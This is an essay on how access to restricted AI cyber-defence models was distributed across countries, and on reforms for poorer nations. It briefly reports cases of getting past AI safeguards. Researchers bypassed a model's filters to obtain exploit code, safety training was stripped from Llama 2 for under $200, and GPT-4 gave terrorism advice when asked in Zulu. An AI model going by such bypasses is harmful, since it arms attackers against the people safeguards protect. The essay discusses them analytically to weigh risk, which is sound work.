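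The announcement named Anthropic and eleven other organisations, all American, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase. Anthropic did not name the 40 or more others that got access. The only foreign body known to be using the model was Britain's AI Security Institute, according to the Financial Times' *Anthropic to expand Mythos access to more than 15 countries*. No Indian company seems to have been in this first group. India's finance minister confirmed that officials were discussing access with Anthropic and the US government, according to Elets CIO's *India Engages US and Anthropic Over Mythos AI Access* (2026).

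On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and health care. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) does not name the countries, but the Financial Times listed 14, citing an unnamed source. Thirteen are rich and the other is India, and none is in Africa, Latin America or Southeast Asia. Adding the United States makes 15, so the list is missing at least one country, which could be a poorer one. Indian government agencies and private firms both got access, but the number of organisations was still in single digits, according to Metro Vaartha's *Govt agencies, private companies among Indian entities given access to Anthropic's Mythos*. India therefore has at most 6% of the new partners, though it has more than a sixth of the world's people.

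A week later Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5, for the general public, had safeguards that blocked most security work. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few Glasswing partners. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to stop any foreign national from using either version, inside or outside the United States. The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both versions off for everyone.

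Some early testers kept the older Preview, including the American companies Dragos and Cisco (Constantin, 2026, *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*), but the European Union's cybersecurity agency lost its access. It is unclear whether the Indian organisations kept theirs.

The government lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 came back only for a set of American organisations (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026), which numbered more than 100 (Fatimah, *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*, 2026). Anthropic was still discussing foreign partners with the government. In September, Mythos 5's successor, Mythos 5.1, was also available only to American organisations, according to the technology site tbreak. Foreign defenders who wanted the stronger version therefore still lacked access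 months after the export controls ended.

Anthropic has since widened access. On 21 August it let customers on its Enterprise plan scan their own code with Mythos 5 (Anthropic, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). These customers receive a list of flaws and suggested repairs but can't give the model other instructions. On 6 October Anthropic began letting security workers, including individuals on ordinary paid plans, apply to use Mythos 5.1 directly.

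| Date in 2026 | What changed | Poorer countries known to benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos Preview goes to 11 named partners and more than 40 others | none |
| 2 June | about 150 more organisations join | India |
| 12 June | the US bars foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | none |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide, Mythos 5 only in the US | any where Anthropic sells Fable 5 |
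| 21 August | Enterprise customers can scan their code with Mythos 5 | open to such customers, but no countries named |
| 6 October | security workers can apply to use Mythos 5.1 directly | open to applicants, but no countries named |

### What the delay was for

Finding a software flaw protects people only after someone confirms it, tells the developers, writes a repair (a patch) and persuades users to install it. By June, Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic said that checking and patching had become the bottleneck. If the company had released the model to everyone in April, attackers could have used it to search for the same flaws while that backlog was growing.

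Anthropic had a commercial reason to advertise a model as too powerful to release, since it filed to go public the day before the June expansion. But others also thought the danger was real. Britain's institute found that the model could carry out attacks that would take human professionals days, according to the Financial Times. On the day of the launch, the software developer Simon Willison published *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026).

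The head start could only be short. Within two months OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, which the Financial Times described as similarly capable, and gave it to a larger group of trusted partners. Anthropic expected many other companies to catch up within 6 to 12 months and warned that some might release their models without safeguards. A delay of that length is useful for repairing widely used software, but it can't keep the capability from attackers permanently.

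### Do repairs reach countries without access?

Computers in Nairobi mostly run the same operating systems and browsers as computers in New York. When an American company uses Mythos to find a flaw in Linux and the maintainers fix it, a Kenyan bank can install the fix for free. In this respect, restricting Mythos differs from hoarding a vaccine, since a dose that goes to one person can't go to another. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations in April, and in August it set aside $35 million in credits for similar work, which should help anyone who uses the software they maintain.

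Shared repairs do nothing for software that only one country uses, such as a tax portal, a national identity system or a local bank's app. ThePrint reported in May that Indian firms run many of India's public systems, including the service-tax system, which Infosys operates. Apple's engineers have no reason or right to look for flaws in that system. Once some Indian organisations had access to Mythos, they could at least begin to check their own code. A Kenyan ministry could not do the same, even though its systems might contain equally old mistakes.

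Organisations that are slow to install updates also stay vulnerable. In 2017 the WannaCry malware spread to more than 200,000 computers and disrupted hospitals across England, although Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier. Poorer countries have more old machines and unlicensed software, which often miss updates. A fix can also help attackers, because they can compare the new version with the old one, work out the flaw and attack whoever hasn't updated. AI makes that comparison faster, so the many fixes that protected well-run organisations may have made badly run ones less safe for a while.

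Access to Mythos would have helped much more with local software than with slow updates. A hospital running an obsolete version of Windows mainly needs newer computers and someone to maintain them. The case against excluding poorer countries is therefore strongest for organisations that write their own code and have the engineers to repair it, as some in Kenya, Nigeria and Brazil do.

Anthropic's choice of partners made some sense. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. An attack that stopped every digital payment in Kenya wouldn't meet that standard, because Kenya has fewer than 60 million people. It might still be a catastrophe under Ireri and colleagues' proposal to measure losses against the size of a country's economy. But Nigeria, Indonesia and Brazil weren't on the Financial Times' list, even though all three have national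 systems that serve enough people to meet the standard. Apart from India and Switzerland, the countries listed are all military allies or close intelligence partners of the United States. Many of them also have companies whose products the rest of the world relies on, such as Samsung in South Korea and the payments network Swift in Belgium, so alliances aren't the only plausible explanation.

### The cost of being left out

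Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) warned that most governments, central banks and organisations could come to depend on American firms for cybersecurity. It also pointed out that most decision-makers lacked the information to prepare for a crisis. The paper appeared the day after the June expansion, so its statement that the rest of the world was excluded was slightly out of date, but well over 150 countries still had no known access.

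Briefings can partly solve that second problem. In May, Anthropic was preparing to brief the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial rules for the G20 economies, according to TechCentral, citing the Financial Times. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England and the Board's chair, had asked for the briefing. Argentina, Brazil, India, Indonesia, Mexico and South Africa belong to the Board, so several poorer countries could expect to hear about weaknesses in the financial system even if they could not use the model. Kenya and Nigeria are not members. A general warning that banking software is full of flaws is also of limited use, because each bank still has to find the flaws in its own software.

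But access is also of limited use without people who can act on the results. *The Mythos of Digital Sovereignty* (Jili, 2026) connects access to frontier AI with institutional capacity. Suppose a Nairobi bank with three security engineers scans its software with a frontier model and gets a list of 500 possible flaws. The engineers have to work out which ones are real, repair them without breaking the bank's systems, and keep the list secret in the meantime, because a thief could use it to break in. For a while the bank might be worse off. This is a good reason to offer training and money along with access. But waiting until the bank has more engineers makes little sense, because people learn to use such a model largely by using it.

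Trying to do without foreign technology can fail too. Drawing on research in Kenya, *Rethinking Digital Sovereignty* (2026) argues that policies adopted in the name of digital sovereignty sometimes deepen dependence. For instance, a government might build a national cybersecurity centre but rely on a foreign supplier for every update to its equipment, so the supplier could still decide how well the centre worked.

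The rules have been much more open since October. In Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, the lowest of three levels covers defensive work such as analysing malicious software, and Anthropic aims to decide on applications within two days. An individual needs a paid plan, an identity document and a phone with a camera, while organisations must also meet some security requirements. The second level, for simulated attacks, requires more evidence. A small testing firm can qualify with a year-old business registration, at least two certified testers, public information about its services and proof of recent work. A good firm in Lagos could probably manage that, though certificates that an American firm can easily afford are a bigger expense for a Nigerian one.

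Anthropic works with the US government to review every application for the highest level, which covers simulated attacks on systems such as power grids. Most operators of critical infrastructure don't need this level for defence. But if an African power company applied for it, a foreign government would help assess the application.

Under the October version of the rules, Anthropic also considers an applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone will divert the model to other uses or that a government will force the applicant to share it. It is particularly cautious about organisations that mainly serve armies, intelligence agencies or the police. These precautions are reasonable because some African governments already use imported technology to watch their opponents, and one that could order a local telecoms company to hand over Mythos might use it to break into journalists' phones.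 But the same test could exclude a hospital because of its government's record, and patients would lose protection even though they may not have chosen that government.

### The June export order

Companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools, as Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) observed three days before the export order. The order showed that the US government could immediately overrule the companies' decisions.

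The order also seems to have done little for security. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, several less capable ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the exploit code. Anthropic was defending its own product, but outside experts agreed with its main point. According to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), more than 40 people, led by Facebook's former security chief Alex Stamos, signed a letter arguing that other leading models had the same problem and that the order hurt defenders more than attackers.

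A defender of the order could reply that governments sometimes have to act before they are sure. If officials suspect that millions of people can bypass a dangerous model's safeguards, a pause of under three weeks does little harm compared with a serious cyberattack. Anthropic itself says that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent legal process. But this argument supports a pause for everyone. As written, the order would have let an American criminal in Ohio keep using Fable 5 while a hospital's security officer in Nairobi lost access. Nationality is a poor guide to who will misuse a model, although the government may have been more worried about foreign states than about ordinary criminals.

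The direct damage to poorer countries was small because Fable 5 had been available for only three days and Anthropic's other models kept working. The precedent is more worrying. Chatham House had argued on 3 June that aligning with a superpower would not guarantee access to the best models in a crisis, and nine days later the European Union's cybersecurity agency lost access. If a close partner with a large market can be cut off without warning, Kenya has little reason to expect better treatment. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the US also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

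### Is this like the nuclear treaty?

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, is the best-known attempt to keep a dangerous technology in a few hands. It recognises only the five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections. In return, Article IV protects their right to peaceful nuclear technology and commits members to sharing it, and Article VI commits every member to negotiating in good faith towards disarmament.

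India never signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the prime minister who soon became foreign minister, defended the tests in a *Foreign Affairs* article called *Against Nuclear Apartheid*. He argued that the five recognized nuclear powers treated the weapons as essential to their own security but illegitimate for everyone else's. In his view, treaty members had made that division permanent when they extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995. He also argued that India had gained nothing measurable from decades of restraint.

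South Africa's history complicates the comparison to apartheid. The white minority government secretly built six nuclear bombs, then dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991. Nelson Mandela's government, which had far more reason than Singh to object to anything resembling apartheid, helped to secure the treaty's extension in 1995. South Africa has since complained that the nuclear powers are disarming too slowly, but it evidently thought an unequal treaty could still be worth having, because a world with more nuclear-armed states would be more dangerous for Africans too.

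Restrictions on AI most resemble those on nuclear weapons in who is allowed to have the technology. Countries that developed it first keep it and ask everybody else to trust them with it. The United States and China continue to build stronger models, just as the nuclear powers kept improving their weapons. But the excluded countries also benefit from some of the restrictions, because fewer attackers will have the technology.

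The August arrangement for Mythos also resembles the nuclear fuel trade. Suppliers sell reactor fuel but try not to spread the technology for enriching uranium, which can also make material for bombs. Anthropic's Enterprise customers get repairs from Mythos but can't direct the model. Both arrangements protect against misuse but leave the customer dependent on the supplier. India's Tarapur power station, for example, was designed to run on American fuel. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, Congress tightened the law, the American supply stopped, and India had to turn to France.

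The AI restrictions also differ from the treaty, and some of the differences make the restrictions look better. The treaty's categories are permanent, while individual security researchers could apply for a Mythos model six months after the first announcement. The treaty also requires countries without nuclear weapons to promise not to build them, whereas nothing in the Mythos case stops India or Brazil from training a similar model if they can afford to.

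Two differences make the AI restrictions look worse than the nuclear treaty. First, a hospital has no use for a nuclear weapon, but it could use Mythos to protect its patients' records, so being excluded harms it more. Second, the nuclear treaty is a bargain that its members agreed to, and they can cite Articles IV and VI when the nuclear powers fall short. Kenya never agreed to the restrictions on Mythos and has no comparable promise to cite. Anthropic has said that it wants to widen access, so "apartheid" is too strong a word for what happened in 2026. But Anthropic can change its mind, and the US government can overrule it. Singh's complaint about restraint without reward therefore fits fairly well. Some people have proposed access agreements that would give excluded countries something in return.

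A treaty of this kind would also be hard to enforce for AI. Enriching uranium takes large plants, and inspectors can measure what goes in and out of them. Training a frontier model also takes large facilities, but the finished model is a file, and once somebody publishes it, inspectors can't count the copies.

### Open-weight models as a way out

Some developers do publish that file. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and run the model on their own computers. Users don't need the developer's permission to keep using it, and they can train it further on local material. Jacaranda Health, a non-profit that runs a text-message service for pregnant women and new mothers in Kenya, trained Meta's Llama model further to answer their questions in Swahili. An order like the one of 12 June could not have switched that model off.

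Open-weight models can also cost less. A developer in Nairobi who uses a closed model pays a foreign company for every request, usually at prices set in dollars. With an open-weight model, the main costs are computing and staff, which can be modest if the model is small. The developer can also keep patients' messages on a local server, which addresses part of the data claim, and can run the model where the internet connection is poor.

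Open-weight models can also be good enough for some security work. Anthropic found that Kimi K2.7, whose developer publishes its models' weights, could identify the same flaws as Fable 5. Those flaws were fairly simple, so the result doesn't show that Kimi could match Mythos on harder ones. But Anthropic's forecast in June implied that many companies would have models like Mythos between December 2026 and June 2027, and any of them could publish the weights.

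Banks and ministries in a country that Anthropic left out in April could then scan their own software without asking anyone, but criminals would get the same tool on the same day. A developer can't rely on safeguards to keep them from misusing it. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues removed most of the safety training from Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model with a single graphics processor and less than $200. Anthropic runs its filters for Fable 5 on computers it controls, but someone running a downloaded model can leave such filters out.

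Released weights also can't be recalled. When the US government objected to Fable 5, Anthropic disabled it within hours, then trained a better filter and put the model back. A developer that discovered a dangerous ability in an open-weight model could delete its own copy and ask others to do the same, but thousands of people might already have the file. This permanence makes open weights attractive to a country that fears an American order to shut off a model, but it worries people who study catastrophic risk because a criminal can keep the weights as easily as a Kenyan hospital can.

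Delaying the release of an open-weight model protects people from some dangers more than others. A software flaw that the model finds next year may do little harm if defenders have already patched it, so delay makes this danger much smaller, at least for people who install updates. But if a model could help an untrained person make a pathogen, waiting six months to publish the weights would not make people immune. Most of the potential victims live in poorer countries, which would gain little independence from the release and share fully in the risk.

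Open weights don't end dependence on foreign technology either. Kimi K2, a 2025 predecessor of Kimi K2.7, has about a trillion weights. At one byte each, they take up 1,000 gigabytes of memory. Holding them requires at least 13 AI chips with 80 gigabytes each, and each chip costs tens of thousands of dollars. In January 2025, the Biden administration published a rule that would have capped sales of advanced AI chips to most countries, including Kenya and India, but the Trump administration dropped it that May, before companies had to comply. Many African developers would have to rent computing from American or Chinese cloud companies, which can also cut them off. Because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, users who want the next version depend on a Chinese company's decision to publish it.

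This is still a milder form of dependence. If Moonshot, the company behind Kimi, stopped publishing its models, a Kenyan developer could keep using the last one and would fall behind only gradually. The most useful applications often don't need the strongest model. A service that answers pregnant women's questions in Swahili needs good Swahili and sound medical advice far more than the ability to break into operating systems. If governments restricted the release of weights only for models that gave real help with weapons or major attacks, that service could continue largely unchanged. A Kenyan security firm might lose something it needed, and it would want to know who had decided which models were too dangerous and whether anyone in Kenya had been able to check that decision.

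## Which reforms would answer the critique, and what would they cost?

Critics have proposed several reforms that would give people like that Kenyan firm's engineers a way to check decisions about dangerous models, or at least a larger share of the benefits. Some would have few drawbacks, and a few would also make an AI catastrophe less likely. Others would give poorer countries more control by weakening safeguards that also protect those countries.

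Inviting more countries to meetings is the easiest reform, but it may change nothing. In *At the Tensions of South and North*, Png (2022) borrows the term "paradox of participation" from research on foreign aid. It means that an institution can include people in proportion to their numbers and still harm them, because others keep control of the money, the agenda and the decisions. Png, who co-wrote *Decolonial AI*, cites work on development projects that found little evidence that participation improved the lives of the poorest people in the long run.

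Png wants governments, researchers and campaigners from poorer countries to have three roles in AI governance. The first is to challenge rules and systems that exclude people, as the Nubian Rights Forum and the Kenya Human Rights Commission did when they took Kenya's digital identity system to court. The second is to interpret harm. For example, South Africa's Smart ID reminds some citizens of the population register that the apartheid government used to segregate them, a connection that a foreign engineer would probably miss. The third is to supply other ways of governing, including sharing decisions inside existing institutions, building alliances outside them such as the Group of 77, and sometimes not using a system at all.

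The second role only partly fits catastrophic risk. Living in Nairobi helps someone judge what a nerve agent attack would do to the city's hospitals, but not whether a model can design the agent. Png also points out that international AI initiatives often ask civil society groups to advise them for free. Paying those groups would be an inexpensive first step.

### An African safety institute

Segun and colleagues report that only 11 of the 41 African countries in a global index showed any activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability. Their 2025 agenda has five parts: policy based on human rights, an African AI safety institute, public education, an early warning system that works in at least 25 African languages and covers deepfakes and disinformation, and a yearly African Union forum.

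The institute would test models made in Africa, study risks on the continent and advise governments. It would try to get enough computing power to evaluate frontier models, which would be difficult because Africa has less than 1% of the world's supercomputers. Segun and colleagues don't say who would run the institute. The African Union's Commission would run the forum for at least ten years. The forum would publish an annual report on incidents and bargain with technology companies for all its members.

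In *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa*, Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo (2025) propose having the Africa AI Council oversee checks on whether AI models in use meet safety standards. Smart Africa, an alliance of 40 African countries, started the council mainly to promote the AI industry. The council would first convene a working group of existing experts, then create a permanent task force to do the checks. The three researchers argue that a shared body would be faster and cheaper than national ones, which could take two years or more to build.

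Sharing a regional institute would probably save money. If its budget were $10 million a year, roughly the average for existing institutes, and the African Union's 55 members split it equally, each would pay about $182,000. Fifty-five national institutes of that size would cost $550 million a year. Experts are harder to find than money, though, and the regional institute would compete with national regulators for the same few people.

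A smaller version, the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security, opened at the University of Cape Town in November 2025 with support from Canadian and British public bodies (AI4D, *Launch of the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security*, 2025). Its work covers harms such as synthetic content and disinformation, particularly those affecting women and girls (African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security, *About the Hub*). Eswatini has launched a standards centre meant to make African businesses less dependent on outside assessments (Omelo, *Africa seeks control of AI safety as Eswatini launches standards centre*).

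Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, warned at a February 2026 roundtable against AI that creates dependency instead of building capacity, according to Digital Watch's *Toward Collective Action* (2026). An African institute that relied on British and Canadian grants would still be partly dependent. Its researchers might choose their own topics, but two foreign governments could close it by not renewing their grants. Even small contributions from African governments would therefore matter.

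The language tests would probably do the most to reduce catastrophic risk. Wiaterek and colleagues note that GPT-4 gave advice on committing terrorism when someone asked in Zulu. An attacker doesn't have to speak Zulu to exploit such a gap, because software can translate both the question and the answer. Better safeguards in Zulu would protect people in Chicago as well as Durban. But the choice of languages could cause resentment. Segun and colleagues warn that if companies favour the African languages with the most customers, speakers of the others will fall further behind.

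### Conditions on development funding

Galdon Clavell and Magaard want aid agencies and charities, which support much of the most consequential AI in poorer countries, to require independent evaluation. They found fewer than twenty published audits and assessments in ten years, and they argue that auditors are scarce because nobody has to hire them. They estimate that dedicated funding for AI in development is $350 to $600 million a year, mostly from about a dozen institutions. They know of none that makes independent evaluation a binding condition.

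Under the proposal, every grant agreement would require and fund evaluation from the design stage onwards. Systems with more power over people would get more scrutiny. Evaluators would test the model and work with local communities to measure what happened to the people affected. The agreement, signed before anyone knew the findings, would guarantee their publication, so that an institution could not bury a report like the one on the Latin American child-welfare system. Funders would add AI risks to the vetting they already do and pay for evaluation tools that work with any company's model.

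If evaluation took 5% of the funding, it would cost $17.5 to $30 million a year. A $30,000 evaluation would add 1% to the cost of a $3 million hospital system but 60% to the cost of a $50,000 pilot, so funders would need a much simpler evaluation for pilots.

Medicine offers an encouraging precedent. In 2005 medical journals began refusing to publish trials that researchers had not registered in advance, and registrations on the main American site tripled within two years. Galdon Clavell and Magaard also cite a study of large, publicly funded heart trials, in which the share reporting a positive result fell from 57% before registration was mandatory to 8% afterwards. Other things changed over the same period, so registration may not explain the whole drop, but the drop is large enough to suggest that researchers had been finding positive results too easily.

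This reform mainly answers the harm claim, and it could make the complaint about rules worse. A lender in Washington would impose terms on a government in Accra, as the World Bank did with its structural adjustment loans in the 1980s. Galdon Clavell and Magaard recognize this danger and want the countries concerned to build and keep the capacity to evaluate. The funder could support this by letting the government choose among independent local evaluators, requiring only that one of them carry out the evaluation and publish it.

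Frontier developers rarely depend on aid, so the condition would seldom affect them directly. At least one exception is the $200 million partnership on health, education and economic mobility in poorer countries that Anthropic and the Gates Foundation announced in May 2026. Galdon Clavell and Magaard worry that a generation of public services could come to depend on one company's model, assessed by that company's own benchmarks. *Bridging the International AI Governance Divide*, a report by Podar, Baffour and other young advocates, mostly from poorer countries, calls for AI safety institutes to write the audit guidelines for aid-funded projects, which would at least separate the evaluator from the seller.

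### Access agreements for defenders

When Anthropic restricted Mythos, the countries it left out had no promise of access to cite. An access agreement would give them one. Podar and colleagues want institutes in rich countries to share safety evaluations with governments in poorer countries before AI systems are deployed there, and to agree in advance how they would send experts in an AI-related crisis. The African Union forum that Segun and colleagues propose could bargain for fair terms and stronger safeguards.

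Under a full agreement built on these ideas, a developer that restricted a model because of its hacking ability might let each participating country's computer emergency team use it to scan the software of local hospitals, banks and ministries. The team could run scans but not direct the model, as under Anthropic's August arrangement for business customers. In return, the country would report incidents and keep unrepaired flaws secret. The developer's government would have to promise notice before cutting off anyone's access, because otherwise another order like the one in June could end the agreement without warning.

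The obvious cost is secrecy. Suppose 50 national teams took part, and each had a 2% chance per year of leaking its list of flaws. The chance of at least one leak in a year would be:

1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 64%

Leaked scan results would mostly expose one country's software, but if the teams could direct the model freely, a thief who got into one account could use it to attack anyone. This is a good reason to offer scanning first, along with money for engineers to make the repairs.

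The 2011 flu agreement, which linked virus samples to vaccines, is only a partial precedent. Indonesia had samples that foreign laboratories needed, whereas Kenya has nothing comparable to withhold from an AI company. Incident reports are useful but less scarce than virus samples. A bloc of 55 countries with 1.5 billion potential customers would have more bargaining power.

### Labour standards in contracts

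Fairwork has argued for global labour standards in AI supply chains, and Kenya's Data Labelers Association has drafted a code of conduct. The simplest way to apply such standards is to write them into the contract between the AI developer and the labelling firm, because they would still apply if the work moved from Nairobi to Kampala. In *Decolonial AI Alignment* (2024), IBM researcher Kush Varshney describes pressing the company to add a contract clause that forbids its suppliers of human feedback from exploiting workers.

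A useful clause would set a minimum wage, limit the hours workers spend on disturbing material, and pay for medical care. It would also need inspections, because workers who fear losing their jobs may not complain. The extra wages would be affordable, since workers' pay was only a small part of what OpenAI spent on its Kenyan project. But more expensive human labels would give companies another reason to replace workers with AI feedback, as they are already doing.

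Better pay would do little to prevent a catastrophe, and supporters needn't claim that it would. Changing non-disclosure agreements to let workers report suspected safety faults to a regulator could help. A labeller could then report, for example, that a filter was failing to catch something dangerous.

### A say in risk thresholds

Suppose a developer accepts a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that its model will contribute to a pandemic that kills 1% of the world's population, or 83 million people. The developer has then accepted an average of 8,300 deaths a year. If the pandemic killed the same share of people in every country, about 6,900 of those deaths would be outside high-income countries. Company frameworks mostly describe capabilities and safeguards without giving a number like this, which makes it harder to see how much risk the developer is accepting.

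Pakistan asked in Geneva for the United Nations to develop safety norms with every country participating as an equal. Podar and colleagues suggest a much weaker reform in which absent governments are consulted after each AI summit about its resolutions and the next agenda. This would be cheap, but those governments would be commenting on decisions others had already made, which is the kind of participation Png warns about.

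Governments would have more influence if companies had to consult them before setting the thresholds. Congress could require this, since most of the developers are American, much as the Espoo Convention requires governments to consult their neighbours about nuclear power stations. The UN's Global Dialogue would be a natural place for this consultation, since its first meeting was already due to consider how to avoid "catastrophic harm", according to a UN News report carried by allAfrica (2026).

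Consultation needn't cause long delays. Governments could discuss thresholds every two years without delaying any particular model. If Congress adopted the waiting period that Amodei proposes between models, people could comment on a new model during that time. Discussing thresholds also requires less secrecy than sharing test results, because people can discuss what chance of disaster is acceptable without learning how to make a pathogen.

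Giving each government a vote would have much greater drawbacks. It could take 193 governments years to agree on a threshold, while developers release new models every few months. The threshold might also be looser than the one a cautious company would choose, since a government that loses thousands of citizens a year to malaria might accept more risk in exchange for faster medical research. The threshold would still be more legitimate, but it would disappoint anyone who supports the reform because they hope for stricter limits.

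### Varshney's decolonial alignment

Varshney wants to change the models themselves. Besides taking people's land, colonisers often replaced their moral beliefs, and Varshney argues that AI companies do something similar when they train one set of values into a closed model and sell it everywhere. Varshney calls the underlying mistake moral absolutism. A company may tell its model to be helpful and harmless, but people disagree about what counts as help or harm.

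Decolonial alignment has four requirements. Application developers must be able to retrain the model for the people who will use it. Values that depend on context must come from those people. The people must be able to express their values in forms other than commands, such as stories. All of this must be cheap enough for them to do. Varshney illustrates the last requirement with the story of Ekalavya, a tribal youth in the *Mahabharata* who taught himself archery in front of a statue of a royal teacher. The teacher then demanded his right thumb as a fee, which left him unable to use what he had learned.

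The main technical change is to add small, removable sets of values to an open model. A language model consists largely of grids of numbers called weight matrices. Ordinary retraining changes every number. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original matrix W alone and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product the computer adds to it:

W′ = W + BA

Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, so it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, together they contain 65,536 numbers, or 1/256 as many. A health charity could afford to train such an adapter even if it could never afford to retrain the whole model.

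Varshney imagines a public library of these adapters that anyone can copy, revise or challenge. A controller would read a description of the social setting and the user's latest message, then switch on one or more adapters. It would use a contextual bandit, an algorithm that learns from feedback which option works best in each situation. When Varshney wrote, researchers had tried such a controller in earlier AI systems but not with language models, and nobody had worked out how to turn a story, a dance or a painting into reliable training material.

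The philosophy behind Varshney's scheme comes from Hinduism, which distinguishes duties common to everyone from duties that depend on a person's situation. Telling the truth is a common duty, for example, but a doctor may lie to protect a patient from shock. Under the scheme, a hospital could train an adapter to follow its community's view of when such a lie is right, and a hospital elsewhere could use a different one.

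Members of a community also disagree with each other. Suppose a clinic's model uses an adapter based on what local elders believe about family life, and a 17-year-old asks it about contraception. The elders may want the model to send her to her parents, which she may strongly want to avoid. Varshney acknowledges that critics associate Hindu tradition with caste and patriarchy, and suggests deliberation and methods from voting theory to resolve conflicts between values. These methods can combine people's views, but someone still has to decide whose views to include.

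Testing would also get harder. If a library had only 20 adapters and the controller could switch on any combination of them, the model would have 2^20 (just over a million) versions, and an evaluator could check only a sample.

### Do plural values help against catastrophic misuse?

Plural values are most useful where people reasonably disagree, such as over how frankly to discuss a terminal illness. But almost no community wants its neighbours to be able to make smallpox. Varshney's framework allows for this agreement because not harming living beings is one of its common duties. Local values would therefore add very little to a safeguard against biological weapons, but the openness Varshney demands could remove the safeguard.

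Varshney notes that further training can undo a model's alignment and objects that companies with closed models don't allow such training. A clinic could use that freedom to improve a model's advice on childbirth, but a terrorist could use it to make the same model stop refusing questions about pathogens. Varshney responds to the objection that loosely controlled models are too dangerous by citing a 2023 argument that the extra risk is negligible. That was a reasonable view of 2023's open models, but the risk depends on what a model can do, and models have since become far more capable. Varshney also argues that the objection is paternalistic and that dismantling such arguments is itself decolonial. But a paternalistic warning can still be correct, so this doesn't show that a model is safe to release.

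The developer of a model with dangerous abilities could compromise by keeping the weights and running its weapons filters on its own computers, while letting communities add adapters for language, manners and moral advice. Varshney would probably find this inadequate because the company would still decide what others could change, and Varshney has called OpenAI's customisable chatbots superficial for much the same reason. But most useful local services don't need a model with dangerous abilities, so they could have everything Varshney asks for.

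Some disagreement remains even about weapons, because every filter blocks some legitimate questions. Lassa fever, for example, is endemic in Nigeria. A scientist in Lagos who studies the virus might need an answer that a strict filter blocks, and slower research would mostly harm Nigerians. So even though Nigerian scientists want to prevent an attack as much as anyone in California does, they should help decide how strict the filter is.

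### Which reforms also reduce catastrophic risk?

| Reform | Main proposers | Claims it answers | Main costs | Likely effect on catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African safety institute | Segun and colleagues; Wiaterek and colleagues, as a task force | harm, rules | scarce experts, computing power | lower, especially through language tests |
| Evaluation as a condition of funding | Galdon Clavell and Magaard; Podar and colleagues | harm | slower projects, embarrassing publicity | little change |
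| Access agreements for defenders | parts in Segun and colleagues and in Podar and colleagues | harm, rules | leaks, engineers' time | lower for cyberattacks if teams can only scan |
| Labour standards | Fairwork, Data Labelers Association | labour | higher prices, perhaps fewer jobs | little change |
| Consultation on thresholds | Pakistan, which wants more than consultation | rules | some delay | uncertain |
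| Adaptable open models | Varshney | rules, partly data | harder testing, removable safeguards | higher if the model has dangerous abilities |

Even someone who rejects the whole colonial critique should want more language tests and incident reports. Language tests need fluent speakers much more than weapons scientists, so they would take few people away from other safety work. An incident report from Lagos could prevent the same model failure in London. Podar and colleagues add that weak rules in one country can endanger others. In the 1980s, companies in rich countries shipped toxic waste to places with weaker laws, until governments adopted the Basel Convention to control the trade. An AI developer could similarly move risky work to a country with no one to inspect it, so helping that country build a regulator would protect other countries too.

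Openly releasing the weights of dangerous models is the reform that most clearly conflicts with safety. Broadening the mandate of existing institutes could also reduce safety if governments asked them to audit welfare systems without giving them more staff. Labour standards and funding conditions have little effect on safety, so people can judge them by their effects on workers and on the people AI systems score.

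### Joining or refusing

Some decolonial writers would object that most of these reforms leave unjust institutions in charge. *Mohawk Interruptus* (2014), by the Mohawk anthropologist Audra Simpson, describes people who refuse Canadian or American citizenship because accepting it would concede those states' right to grant it. In 2010 an Iroquois lacrosse team missed the world championship in England because its players would not travel on American or Canadian passports and Britain would not accept their Iroquois passports.

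Png draws on several writers for reasons to distrust an invitation. The Bolivian sociologist Silvia Rivera Cusicanqui criticises leaders who call for revolutionary change but make only superficial changes to existing power. The Brazilian educator Paulo Freire argued that oppressors need injustice to continue so that they can go on being generous. Marjo Lindroth and Heidi Sinevaara-Niskanen describe a "violence of care" in how global climate governance includes indigenous people. On this view, Kenya's presence in the testing network could make the network look fairer while other members kept writing its guidance. Png nevertheless treats inclusion as a first step towards shared control, and doesn't conclude that countries should stay away.

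Wiaterek and colleagues give the most practical reason to join, which is that members learn about risks nobody would otherwise disclose to them. A country that stays out also leaves decisions about thresholds to the people who already make them. If Kenya left the network, the other members would carry on, but probably with nobody to check the answers in Kiswahili.

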